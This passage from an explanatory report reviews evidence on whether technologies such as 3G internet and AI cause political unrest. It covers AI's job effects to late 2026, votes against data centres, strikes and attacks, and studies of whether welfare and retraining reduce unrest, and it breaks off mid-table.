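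In the average region, 39 per cent of the population gained 3G coverage during the decade. This expansion reduced the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. Older networks, which could carry calls and texts but very little internet traffic, had no such effect.

Much of the lost trust seems to come from people being better informed. After a corruption scandal, the belief that the government was corrupt grew more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government. On average, 3G did not change confidence in the local police, as expected if people can judge their own police without the internet. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories also contributed, but they describe how such stories spread widely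 on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election.

This study found lower trust, which is not the same as unrest, and did not measure protests. It also found that the decade's expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in 33 European democracies. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists gained 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

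The Russian and 3G results seem to conflict, since VK increased support for the government and 3G reduced it. Both could be right, because the two studies cover different countries and VK carried little criticism of the government on average. Protests also depend on a small minority, so VK could help a few hundred committed opponents in a city to meet while most of its users became slightly happier with the government.

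### Censorship and surveillance

Guriev and colleagues found that 3G reduced trust in government only in countries that did not censor the internet. This suggests that censorship works, but people who live under it may also be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government.

Censors do not need to silence all criticism. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left many attacks on officials online but deleted posts that could lead to collective action. The government seemed more worried about coordination than about information. Officials can also use the remaining posts to learn where trouble is likely.

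Russia's security service asked VK to shut down opposition groups during the protests of December 2011, and Durov publicly refused. By his account, the service demanded the personal data of Ukrainian protest organisers in December 2013. He refused again, and by April 2014 he had sold his shares and lost control of the company.

Blocking a medium can also provoke the unrest that a government wants to prevent. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Four days later, young people protested against the ban and corruption. Nineteen people died that day, most shot by police, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The ban was one cause among several, but it gave people with different complaints a shared reason to protest at the same time.

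### Did the speed of change matter?

Most of this evidence is about whether people had a technology, not how quickly they got it. Rubin compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that didn't, and treated a press that had arrived five years earlier the same as one that had arrived thirty years earlier. The Russian study compared numbers of users in a single year. Lightning slowed the spread of phones in Africa, but Manacorda and Tesei used it to estimate the effect of having coverage.

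Guriev and colleagues come closest to testing whether the speed of change matters. They examined 452 regions where 3G coverage rose by more than 50 percentage points in one year. Approval of the government fell soon afterward, by about as much as their main results would predict. If people or governments had needed time to adjust, one would expect sudden coverage to reduce approval more than gradual coverage.

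If unrest came from a temporary lag in adjustment, the effect of a new medium should fade as governments adapt. Manacorda and Tesei do not settle whether their results would hold after phones had finished spreading. The effect of 3G on government approval stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2017, which is evidence against a lag that ends within ten years, at least for trust in government.

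## Is artificial intelligence causing unrest?

Printing presses and phones made it easier for people to act together on grievances that those technologies had not created. Artificial intelligence (AI) could also create grievances, if it takes work from people faster than they can find more. By late 2026, however, the job losses that researchers could link to AI were small and fell mostly on people starting their careers. There was plenty of opposition to AI, but most of it was legal, and much of it was not about jobs.

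### The effect on jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

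| Workers in the payroll data | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Their headline figure is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. Employment fell by 11 per cent in the exposed group and grew by 10 per cent in the other (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations.

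Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. This is closer to the frustration that Huntington described, in which people get an education and then cannot find work that uses it. It is not displacement in the strict sense, because a graduate whom nobody hires as a programmer has not lost a job.

AI may not be the whole cause. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results descriptive and urge caution because the employment gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when technology firms are excluded. The losses are also mainly in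 occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. That pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work, so AI is a likely contributor.

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude than among other workers. He also did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

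Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject, but its staff do not all agree on it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The forecast runs to 2030 at the latest, so it could still come true, but unemployment has not yet moved towards that range.

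McCrory and the payroll researchers can both be right because they measured different things. Official American statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. A new graduate looking for a first job has no previous occupation, and one who settles for restaurant work is not counted as unemployed. Hiring of junior programmers could therefore collapse without changing the unemployment rate for programmers.

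### Call centres

Chatbots answer customers' questions, so call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. The number fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, but not afterwards.

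People who leave for other work seldom get better jobs. About 11 per cent of them go into technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay.

Outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts employment in the industry at about 1.9 million in 2025, and the industry association reports that call-centre and similar firms added some 60,000 workers that year. AI may be contributing to this growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software helps with language. An American call-centre worker might then lose a job to a Filipino worker with better software, and could reasonably blame either the software or the foreign worker.

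Moving jobs between countries cannot easily explain the fall in the world total, so AI probably accounts for some of it. But the total has fallen by about 5 per cent in nearly three years, which is slow for an industry that many people leave every year. Managers can shrink a call centre as AT&T could shrink a telephone exchange, by not replacing workers who leave.

### How local losses disappear in national figures

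A group of workers can lose many jobs with little effect on the national total. Suppose a country has 1 million jobs, and young people in exposed occupations hold 40,000 of them. If employment in that group falls by 11 per cent, it loses 4,400 jobs. If employment everywhere else grows by 6.7 per cent, the rest of the economy gains about 64,300 jobs, and total employment still rises by 6 per cent. If the young workers' employment had instead grown by 10 per cent, the total would have risen by 6.8 per cent. Over three and a half years, that difference of 0.8 percentage points is hard to separate from the effects of interest rates, immigration and retirement.

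The national figures are hard to interpret, as the American economy of late 2026 shows. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports that the unemployment rate fell from 4.5 per cent to 4.0 per cent in the year to November. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the same year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed. Economists quoted by Carbonaro attribute the shortage of workers to ageing and lower immigration.

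Meanwhile, prices rose by 3.7 per cent and hourly pay by only 3 per cent. Studies of protests in 2026 need to account for this fall in real pay, because it affected far more people than AI's effect on hiring did.

Judging by the payroll figures, the shock from AI appears much smaller than the ones that led to machine breaking. By 1817 more than a third of Yorkshire's croppers had no work at all. The people losing out to AI are also those whom thousands of separate employers did not hire, so they have no shared workplace where they could organise and no particular machine to break.

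### Warnings about speed

The fear that AI will change work too quickly for societies to adjust became mainstream among economists in 2026. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement called "We Must Act Now". Forbes (2026) later counted close to 1,800 endorsements. The signers wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They named large-scale job displacement as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity.

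The third point is a call to build institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans" (quoted in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signers did not claim to have answers (Lichtenberg, 2026). They included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, although staff of AI companies signed as individuals, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals.

The statement is conditional throughout ("may", "could") and predicts neither riots nor a date. One of its organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, went further in the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Korinek was then on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

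The history of steam offers limited support for this contrast. Handloom weavers had decades to adapt to the power loom and still rioted in 1826. More time would have helped them only if other trades had been hiring.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar appeal in August 2026. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), he asks for a plan to make sure that the benefits outweigh the harm. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we need time to prepare" for social, political and economic upheaval. Gates expects customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to disappear first, and thinks robots will change construction and hospitality by the end of the decade.

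According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), Gates thinks the technology is advancing faster than governments and society are preparing for it. This is nearly the same idea as Ogburn's cultural lag. Unlike the economists' statement, the essay describes political upheaval as something people are "about to enter", but Gates's evidence about what AI can do and how little governments have planned doesn't show that upheaval will follow.

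### The case for slower change

These warnings conflate how fast AI models improve, how fast employers use them, and how fast workers lose their jobs as a result. The models have improved extremely fast and their use has spread quickly, but job losses have come much more slowly. In 2026, models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers had adopted AI tools.

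Economists who expect a gradual transition argue that employers have to reorganise work before a new technology can replace many people. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, when owners had replaced buildings designed around a central steam engine with ones designed for many small motors. AI requires less construction, and a firm can start using a new model in an afternoon, but the firm may still take years to decide who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes.

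McCrory's explanation is similar. AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others, and he found no occupation in the government's classification in which Claude handled every task. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Their data stop in 2024, before AI could do long tasks without supervision, so the finding covers only early adoption.

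Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey that beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes, 8 of 16 leading economists expected no net change, 5 expected a net loss and 3 a net gain. Even no net change could involve a great deal of disruption, because 10 million people could lose jobs while 10 million others found them.

Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI would greatly raise productivity, says in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) that it will probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. That is about 16 million jobs in the United States, or 1.6 million a year. American employers already lay off or dismiss roughly that many people every month, so the labour market might absorb the losses if they came evenly. But a dismissed paralegal can usually find work at another law firm, and that would be much harder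 if all the firms had bought the same software. Employers might also make most of the cuts at once in a recession.

### Data centres on the ballot

The largest organised opposition to AI in 2026 was to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict them in 10 states, by CNBC's count, reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of the votes and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

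Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A data centre can raise bills if the local utility has to build power lines and plants for it and spreads the cost over all its customers. It displaces almost nobody in the town where it stands. Residents face the same problems whether the computers run a chatbot or store photographs, and towns have fought warehouses and cryptocurrency mines for similar reasons.

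Fear for jobs may have added to the opposition to data centres. In the US Congress, Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and a few months later he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that some voters can act against. Opposition should have been strongest where many people do office work exposed to AI if fear for jobs was important, and near the proposed sites if bills, noise and water mattered more. Precinct results could help to show which mattered more, but nobody seems to have checked.

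The results also make national opinion look more one-sided than it is. Measures mostly reach the ballot where people have already organised against a project, and towns that welcomed a data centre had less reason to vote on one.

These were votes, so they do not count as unrest. They may have prevented some, since residents who can stop a project at the polls have little reason to sabotage it. This is hard to test because towns that hold votes differ in many ways from towns that do not.

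### Strikes over AI

Workers have also gone on strike over AI, most prominently in the American entertainment industry. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work from May to September 2023, and actors joined them in July. Both groups wanted limits on AI, but they were also in dispute over pay and the fees they receive when streaming services show their work. Writers had complained for years about shorter contracts and smaller teams, which had nothing to do with language models. They would probably have gone on strike without ChatGPT, although perhaps not for as long.

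The strike by American video-game performers from July 2024 to July 2025 is a clearer case. The game companies said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, and protection from AI was the main obstacle to a deal. Performers feared that studios would use recordings of their voices and movements to generate new performances without hiring or paying them.

Like the Lancashire weavers of 1812, the actors and writers were mostly reacting to losses they expected. But unlike the weavers, they had legal unions, and their employers had to negotiate. They bargained over AI when it was only beginning to threaten their work, and neither dispute involved organised sabotage.

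### Attacks on people and property

A few incidents count as unrest or come close to it. On 8 June 2025, people in central Los Angeles set fire to five driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Photographs of the burning cars spread around the world, and some commentators saw a new Luddism. That interpretation is worth testing because driverless taxis threaten taxi drivers' jobs.

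Job loss does not appear to have been the motive for burning Waymo's cars in Los Angeles. A protest over jobs would probably have involved many drivers and slogans about work, and would have followed the cars' arrival. The fires broke out during protests against immigration raids, just after President Trump had ordered the National Guard into the city, and much of the graffiti on the cars attacked the immigration authorities. Waymo had been carrying the general public in Los Angeles since the previous November without anything similar happening. The company said it did not think the crowd had singled out its cars.

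Distrust of surveillance may have contributed, because Waymo's cars carry cameras and police had used their footage in earlier investigations. The cars may also have been convenient targets, since an empty car cannot drive off when a crowd surrounds it and has nobody inside to object. The fires were unrest, and a simple count of attacks on AI property would include all five burned cars, but they are not evidence that AI displacement causes unrest.

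Two attacks in April 2026 were more closely connected to AI. Somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but nobody was injured. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man at the company's offices. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. In Indianapolis, a city councillor who had supported a data centre reported that somebody had fired 13 shots at his house and left a note reading "No data centers".

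One of these attacks seems to have come from fear of extinction and the other from a local planning dispute. Job loss is not a suspected motive in either. Individuals or very small groups carried them out, not crowds like those in the Swing riots. Isolated attacks can be extremely dangerous, but they are weak evidence of how the public will behave.

The absence of riots over lost jobs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the weavers' rising of 1826 came only with a slump. American unemployment was 4 per cent in late 2026, so the country had not yet been through a recession in which employers could use AI instead of rehiring.

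### Public opinion about AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October 2026 poll of Americans, shows that unease about AI is widespread. It also found that 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. But people can dislike the pace of AI because of their children's schoolwork, fake videos, electricity bills or their jobs, and an answer about pace doesn't show which. It is also easy to express disapproval to an interviewer, and most people who disapprove of something never take part in a protest about it.

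Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, examines why the threat of automation might turn people against the political system. The study uses a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their job mainly for the money. About a third valued it mainly for its own sake, 23 per cent for the company of others and 17 per cent for status.

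On average, workers who cared mainly about money had the most negative view of AI's political effects and were the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. But when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply among those who valued work for the purpose, company or status it gave them.

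This fits Kurer's findings about status and right-wing populism. It also suggests that payments to displaced workers might not replace everything they lose. However, each person was surveyed only once, and people who already distrust politics may expect the worst from AI because of that distrust. People who believe the system is rigged also may not act on that belief.

### AI and work in parliament

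People with a grievance about AI may find that few politicians are raising it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and used a language model to find and classify those about AI and work. Attention to the topic was rising, but even in 2026 fewer than 1 in 100 speeches were about it.

| What speakers proposed | Share of all proposals |
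|---|---|
| Investing in AI and helping firms adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for those who lose | 2.3% |

The radical left most clearly supported restrictions on AI, while the radical right mostly sided with conservatives and liberals in promoting it. This is surprising because the radical right appeals to workers whose jobs are vulnerable to robots. Like Trump in 2016, radical right parties seem to gain votes from insecure workers without opposing the technology that makes them insecure.

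Huntington might have seen danger in this, since people are more likely to look for other ways to press their demands when no party takes them up. But politicians may rarely mention compensation in parliament partly because few workers have been displaced so far and voters have not yet demanded much. If job losses grew and the speeches stayed the same, Huntington's explanation would become much more plausible. Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government speak of AI more as an opportunity and opposition parties more as a threat, so parties' positions could change quickly when the government changes.

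### Governance lag

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies the older argument about slow institutions to embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. Liu argues that governments may notice and respond to the effects of robots too late, which would make every other harm worse, and considers this a greater risk than job losses.

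Liu divides the delay into three parts. Observational lag is the time before the effects of robots appear in reliable data. Institutional lag is the time between confirming a problem and making a substantive response, such as a formal review or a new legal duty. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lost out. Public statements do not end any of these lags, so the statement "We Must Act Now" would not count as a response.

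The first delay can arise in a warehouse, for example, when mobile robots take over carrying goods while people still pick, pack and check them. Nobody loses a job at first, so employment statistics don't reflect the change, even though the employer may now need fewer hours of work or be able to demand a faster pace. Dismissals may not appear in the statistics until years later.

Liu's delays improve on Ogburn's dating of lags with hindsight, because a researcher could record when they start and finish as they happen. By this measure, researchers have been quick to observe language models. The payroll researchers published figures for June 2026 in August, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates them every month. The data on robots are much worse. Governments and trade bodies count industrial robots, and China installed 54 per cent of the world's new ones in 2024, but the counts do not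 show which tasks the machines took over.

Liu's argument is weak where it links delayed adjustment to instability. Liu writes that rapid change becomes destabilizing when institutions fail to adjust at the same speed, and gives late tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany as examples. But Liu warns that these examples "do not establish a simple causal path" from technology to political breakdown. Russia also had repression, weak representation and a world war, while Germany had social conflict, limits on public spending and an already fragile constitution. Liu chose the examples because they combine economic upheaval with weak institutions, and describes them as illustrations rather than predictions.

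Unemployment in Germany rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million in early 1932, mainly because of a worldwide depression, not because machines had replaced workers. The collapse of German democracy is therefore evidence that mass unemployment can endanger a weak democracy. It does not show whether robots or AI will cause unemployment on that scale, and so far they have not come close.

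## Do income support and retraining prevent unrest?

Governments and economists usually propose compensating people who lose from technological change, through poor relief, unemployment benefit, wage insurance or retraining. A programme can restore people's incomes and still leave them angry enough to riot or vote for a radical party, so its effects on pay and on politics need separate tests. Economists have tested many programmes for their effect on pay but few for their effect on unrest, and most of the evidence on unrest comes from history or elections.

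### Poor relief in England

The Old Poor Law of 1601 required every English parish to tax local property and support its poorest residents, usually in their own homes. It was unusually generous for its time. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) reports that England spent 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France did in the 1780s. In 1803 relief was worth nearly 9 per cent of the income of the poorer half of households.

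Some contemporaries thought relief could make machines tolerable. Sir Frederick Eden, who published a survey of the poor in 1797, accepted that labour-saving machines put industrious people out of work. He still wanted the machines because they made the country richer, but he thought relief should soften the harm to individuals.

Greif and Iyigun tested whether relief prevented unrest, using records from 39 counties between 1650 and 1830. They compared the money each county had available for relief at six dates with the number of food riots in the years after each date. Where relief per person was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large difference between counties), there were about half as many food riots. In an earlier version of the research, *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (2012), they concluded that the law had reduced violent reactions from people threatened by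 economic change.

The result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance when the calculation allows for anything that affected all counties in the same period, such as a war or a run of bad harvests. It becomes significant again if the last period, 1816 to 1830, is left out, because in those years the counties with more relief had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun think relief had by then begun to encourage population growth, which created more poor people. Alternatively, magistrates may have raised more money where they expected trouble, which would make relief look less calming than it was. The measure of relief is also rough, since for most dates it covers all local taxes, only part of which went to the poor.

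Greif and Iyigun's main results are also about food riots, which differ from machine breaking. They list 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, of which 21 were about food and 13 about new technology. The power-loom riots of 1826 and the Swing riots both fall in the period when more relief was associated with more rioting, so the study gives little reason to think that relief calmed displaced workers.

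Parliament replaced the system in 1834 with a harsher one that tried to make people enter a workhouse to get help. When officials introduced it in the industrial North a few years later, crowds rioted in Bradford and Todmorden, and many opponents of the new law later joined the Chartists.

### Bismarck's insurance and the socialists

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced social insurance in the 1880s, openly aiming to draw workers away from the socialist party, later called the Social Democrats. His government had banned most of the party's activities and its unions in 1878, although socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals. It then added health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889.

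| National election | Socialist share of the vote | Measures in the years before |
|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 9.1% | None |
| 1881 | 6.1% | Ban on socialist organisations |
| 1884 | 9.7% | Health and accident insurance laws |
| 1887 | 10.1% | Health insurance in operation |
| 1890 | 19.7% | Old-age and disability insurance law |

The socialist party won more votes than any other in 1890, but it might have grown anyway as industry expanded. In *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, Kersting (2025) tried to isolate the effect of Bismarck's health insurance reform by comparing 229 constituencies in Prussia, the largest German state. About 35 per cent of manual workers there were already insured through an employer, a craft scheme or a miners' guild. This share varied between constituencies, so the reform gave new cover to many more people in some than in others.

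After the reform, the socialists' vote share rose more in constituencies where more people were newly insured, by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of the population. Kersting adjusted for the share of manual workers, so the result does not simply reflect the number of factories. But he compared constituencies with one another, so his result cannot show how the socialists would have done nationally if Bismarck had never introduced insurance.

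Much of the gain came in the election of 1884, a few weeks before the health insurance began, so workers were reacting to the law and the campaign before they had received any sick pay. Bismarck had admitted in parliament that even modest social reform would not exist without the fear of social democracy, and the socialists often quoted him in their campaigns. They also encouraged workers to join worker-run mutual health funds, which had about 800,000 members in 1885 even though employers paid nothing towards them.

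Insurance may have made the socialist party less revolutionary while making it more popular. The socialists voted against all three laws, but by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held posts in insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008). Macmillan's *The German Empire* says the party became the largest in parliament in 1912 after giving up its revolutionary aims for gradual reform. Consistent with this, Kersting found that the socialists did not gain more from the reform in places where people subscribed to the radical wing's illegal newspaper than they did elsewhere.

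Bismarck's social insurance may have had opposite effects on unrest and votes, reducing the risk of revolt while increasing support for a radical party. The evidence on revolt is much weaker than the evidence on votes, because rising wages and the experience of parliament could also have moderated the socialists. Insurance did not stop workers from protesting. In 1889 about 90,000 coal miners in the Ruhr went on strike and soldiers killed several people, although miners' guilds had provided insurance long before Bismarck did.

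### Budget cuts and unrest since 1919

Another way to test whether support prevents unrest is to see whether unrest rises when governments cut spending. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, studied 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. For each country and year, they added up the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in *The New York Times*.

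When government spending was rising, the average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year, and small cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3 per cent of national income, and about 4 when they reached at least 5 per cent. Tax rises had little effect, which suggests that people were not simply reacting to having less money.

A recession can cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for economic growth. After this adjustment, a cut of 2.5 per cent of national income was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people, an increase of about a fifth on the average of 0.72. Because governments tend to copy their neighbours, they also used nearby countries' spending changes from the year before as an instrumental variable. This raised the estimate to 1.7 more incidents, about ten times as many.

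Ponticelli and Voth explain the difference by arguing that governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, so a simple comparison hides part of the effect. That is reasonable, but an international financial crisis could also hit neighbouring countries one after another and cause both the cuts and the protests. They adjusted for growth in nearby countries, which deals with only some of this problem. Their instrument is also slightly weak in the most cautious version (9.6, against the usual minimum of 10). It is safer to conclude that large cuts increase protest than to rely on the larger estimate.

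The count includes peaceful demonstrations, so it is broader than unrest strictly defined. The spending figures cover all government spending, and the protesters were often not displaced workers. In France in 1995, civil servants and public utility workers led the strikes against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's budget plan. Most of the protests came right after he announced the plan, before it could have cost most people anything. The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies, perhaps because protest is more dangerous elsewhere.

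### Austerity and the Brexit vote

In the United Kingdom, the government elected in 2010 cut welfare payments heavily, and in 2016 the country voted by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent to leave the European Union. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) links the cuts to the vote. Welfare spending per person fell by 23.4 per cent in the average district between 2010 and 2015, but the cuts ranged from 6.2 to 46.3 per cent across districts. The UK Independence Party (UKIP) gained more support where the cuts were deeper.

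The cuts were deepest in the poorest districts, which might have turned to UKIP anyway. Fetzer therefore also used survey data from repeated interviews with members of about 40,000 households. After cuts such as the reduction in housing benefit for social housing tenants with a spare bedroom, the people affected became more likely to support UKIP and to believe that officials did not care about people like them. This is better evidence than a comparison of districts because it shows the same people changing their minds.

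Fetzer estimated that austerity raised UKIP's vote share by between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points, and that support for leaving the EU would have been at least 6 points lower without it. A shift of 2 points would have reversed the referendum result. But the second estimate assumes that new UKIP votes turned into votes to leave at the usual rate, and, as in the American election that year, other causes could also have decided a vote that close. An earlier abstract, quoted in a blog post also titled *"Did Austerity Cause Brexit?"* (2019), described UKIP support as "strongly and causally associated" with austerity. The published version uses the more cautious phrase "significant association".

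### Does adding support have the opposite effect?

Even if cutting benefits makes people angrier, raising them may not make people calmer. People who lose a payment know what they lost, when they lost it and whom to blame, while people who receive a new one may soon take it for granted. A new programme may also help different people from those who lost payments.

In *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, Foster and Frieden studied 189 national elections in western Europe from 1990 to 2017 and a large survey of voters. Higher spending on labour market programmes was associated with less support for populists, especially when the money replaced lost income. They estimate that spending 25 per cent above the average would lower the chance that a typical voter supported a populist party from 13 to 7 per cent. A 20 per cent cut was associated with an increase of 6 percentage points.

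These effects are equal and opposite, because a 20 per cent cut exactly reverses a 25 per cent rise (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). This is the best evidence that more support would calm voters as much as cuts anger them, but it is weak evidence of cause, as Foster and Frieden acknowledge. Countries with generous benefits also tend to have strong unions and many other policies that could affect how people vote.

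In 2019 the political scientist Jane Gingrich examined whether welfare spending reduced the effect of automation on votes. According to Foster and Frieden, she found that the spending had "weak or inconsistent" effects on workers facing automation and might even strengthen the far right. But they also cite Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas, who found that unemployment benefits weakened the link between unemployment and far-right votes, and Stephanie Rickard, who found that help for French workers who lost jobs to globalisation modestly reduced right-wing populism.

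Both sets of findings could be right, because unemployment benefit goes to people without jobs, while Kurer found that many radical-right voters have jobs but fear losing status. If this explanation is right, benefits should affect unemployed people's votes more than those of workers at risk from automation. Foster and Frieden did find that cuts had the strongest effect on people who had been unemployed for three months or more.

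### Experiments with cash

A randomised trial avoids comparing countries that differ in many ways. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the political scientist David Broockman and co-authors studied 3,000 low-income Americans. Non-profit organisations chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

The extra money barely changed people's politics. Recipients were no more likely to vote, and their trust in government, support for democracy and party loyalties stayed much the same. They felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, and about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale towards their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch, which ran the trial, suggests in its *Key Findings* that the money put them in a better mood, which affected how they judged other things.

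The trial is strong evidence that cash alone does not change political views much, but it leaves open whether compensation prevents unrest. The recipients were poor, but most had not recently lost a trade to a machine. Riots are too rare for a trial of 3,000 people to detect an effect on them. The money came from a charity, so recipients had no reason to thank the government for it. OpenResearch suggests that people may react to a government payment because it comes from the government.

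From 2017 to 2018, Finland's government gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* reports that this raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points, and by 6 to 8 points among occasional voters. Voting is a routine way to express a grievance, so drawing unemployed people into elections might reduce unrest, but the study did not test this.

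The Finnish payment did not discourage work, contrary to the fears of basic income's critics. *Removing welfare traps* found that recipients worked 1.5 days more in the first year than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. The margin of error runs from about 2 days fewer to 5 days more.

Rendleman and Yoder, in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?*, compared American states that introduced tax credits for low-paid workers in different years. Governors who introduced a credit gained votes and approval, but the gain faded after the first few years. This supports the suspicion that people stop noticing a benefit once it becomes normal.

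### What restores displaced workers' pay

The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits while people studied. A government evaluation published in 2012 matched recipients with similar unemployed workers and found recipients earned less, even four years later. This may be because people with the worst prospects were the most likely to join.

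Officials decided whether each group of dismissed workers qualified, and some were more lenient than others. A group's chance of getting help therefore depended partly on which official handled its case, much as in a lottery. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this to get around the problem, linking the officials' decisions to the later earnings of about 300,000 workers.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later studied wage insurance, which the same programme offered to workers aged 50 or over. The insurance paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. A worker who went from $40,000 a year to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the usual limit of $10,000 after two years. The researchers compared workers who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50, because the two groups should otherwise have been nearly identical.

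The retraining programmes with the best results prepare people for jobs in one industry and choose applicants carefully. One of them, Year Up, gives young adults six months of classes and then a six-month internship.

| Programme | Test | Effect on pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
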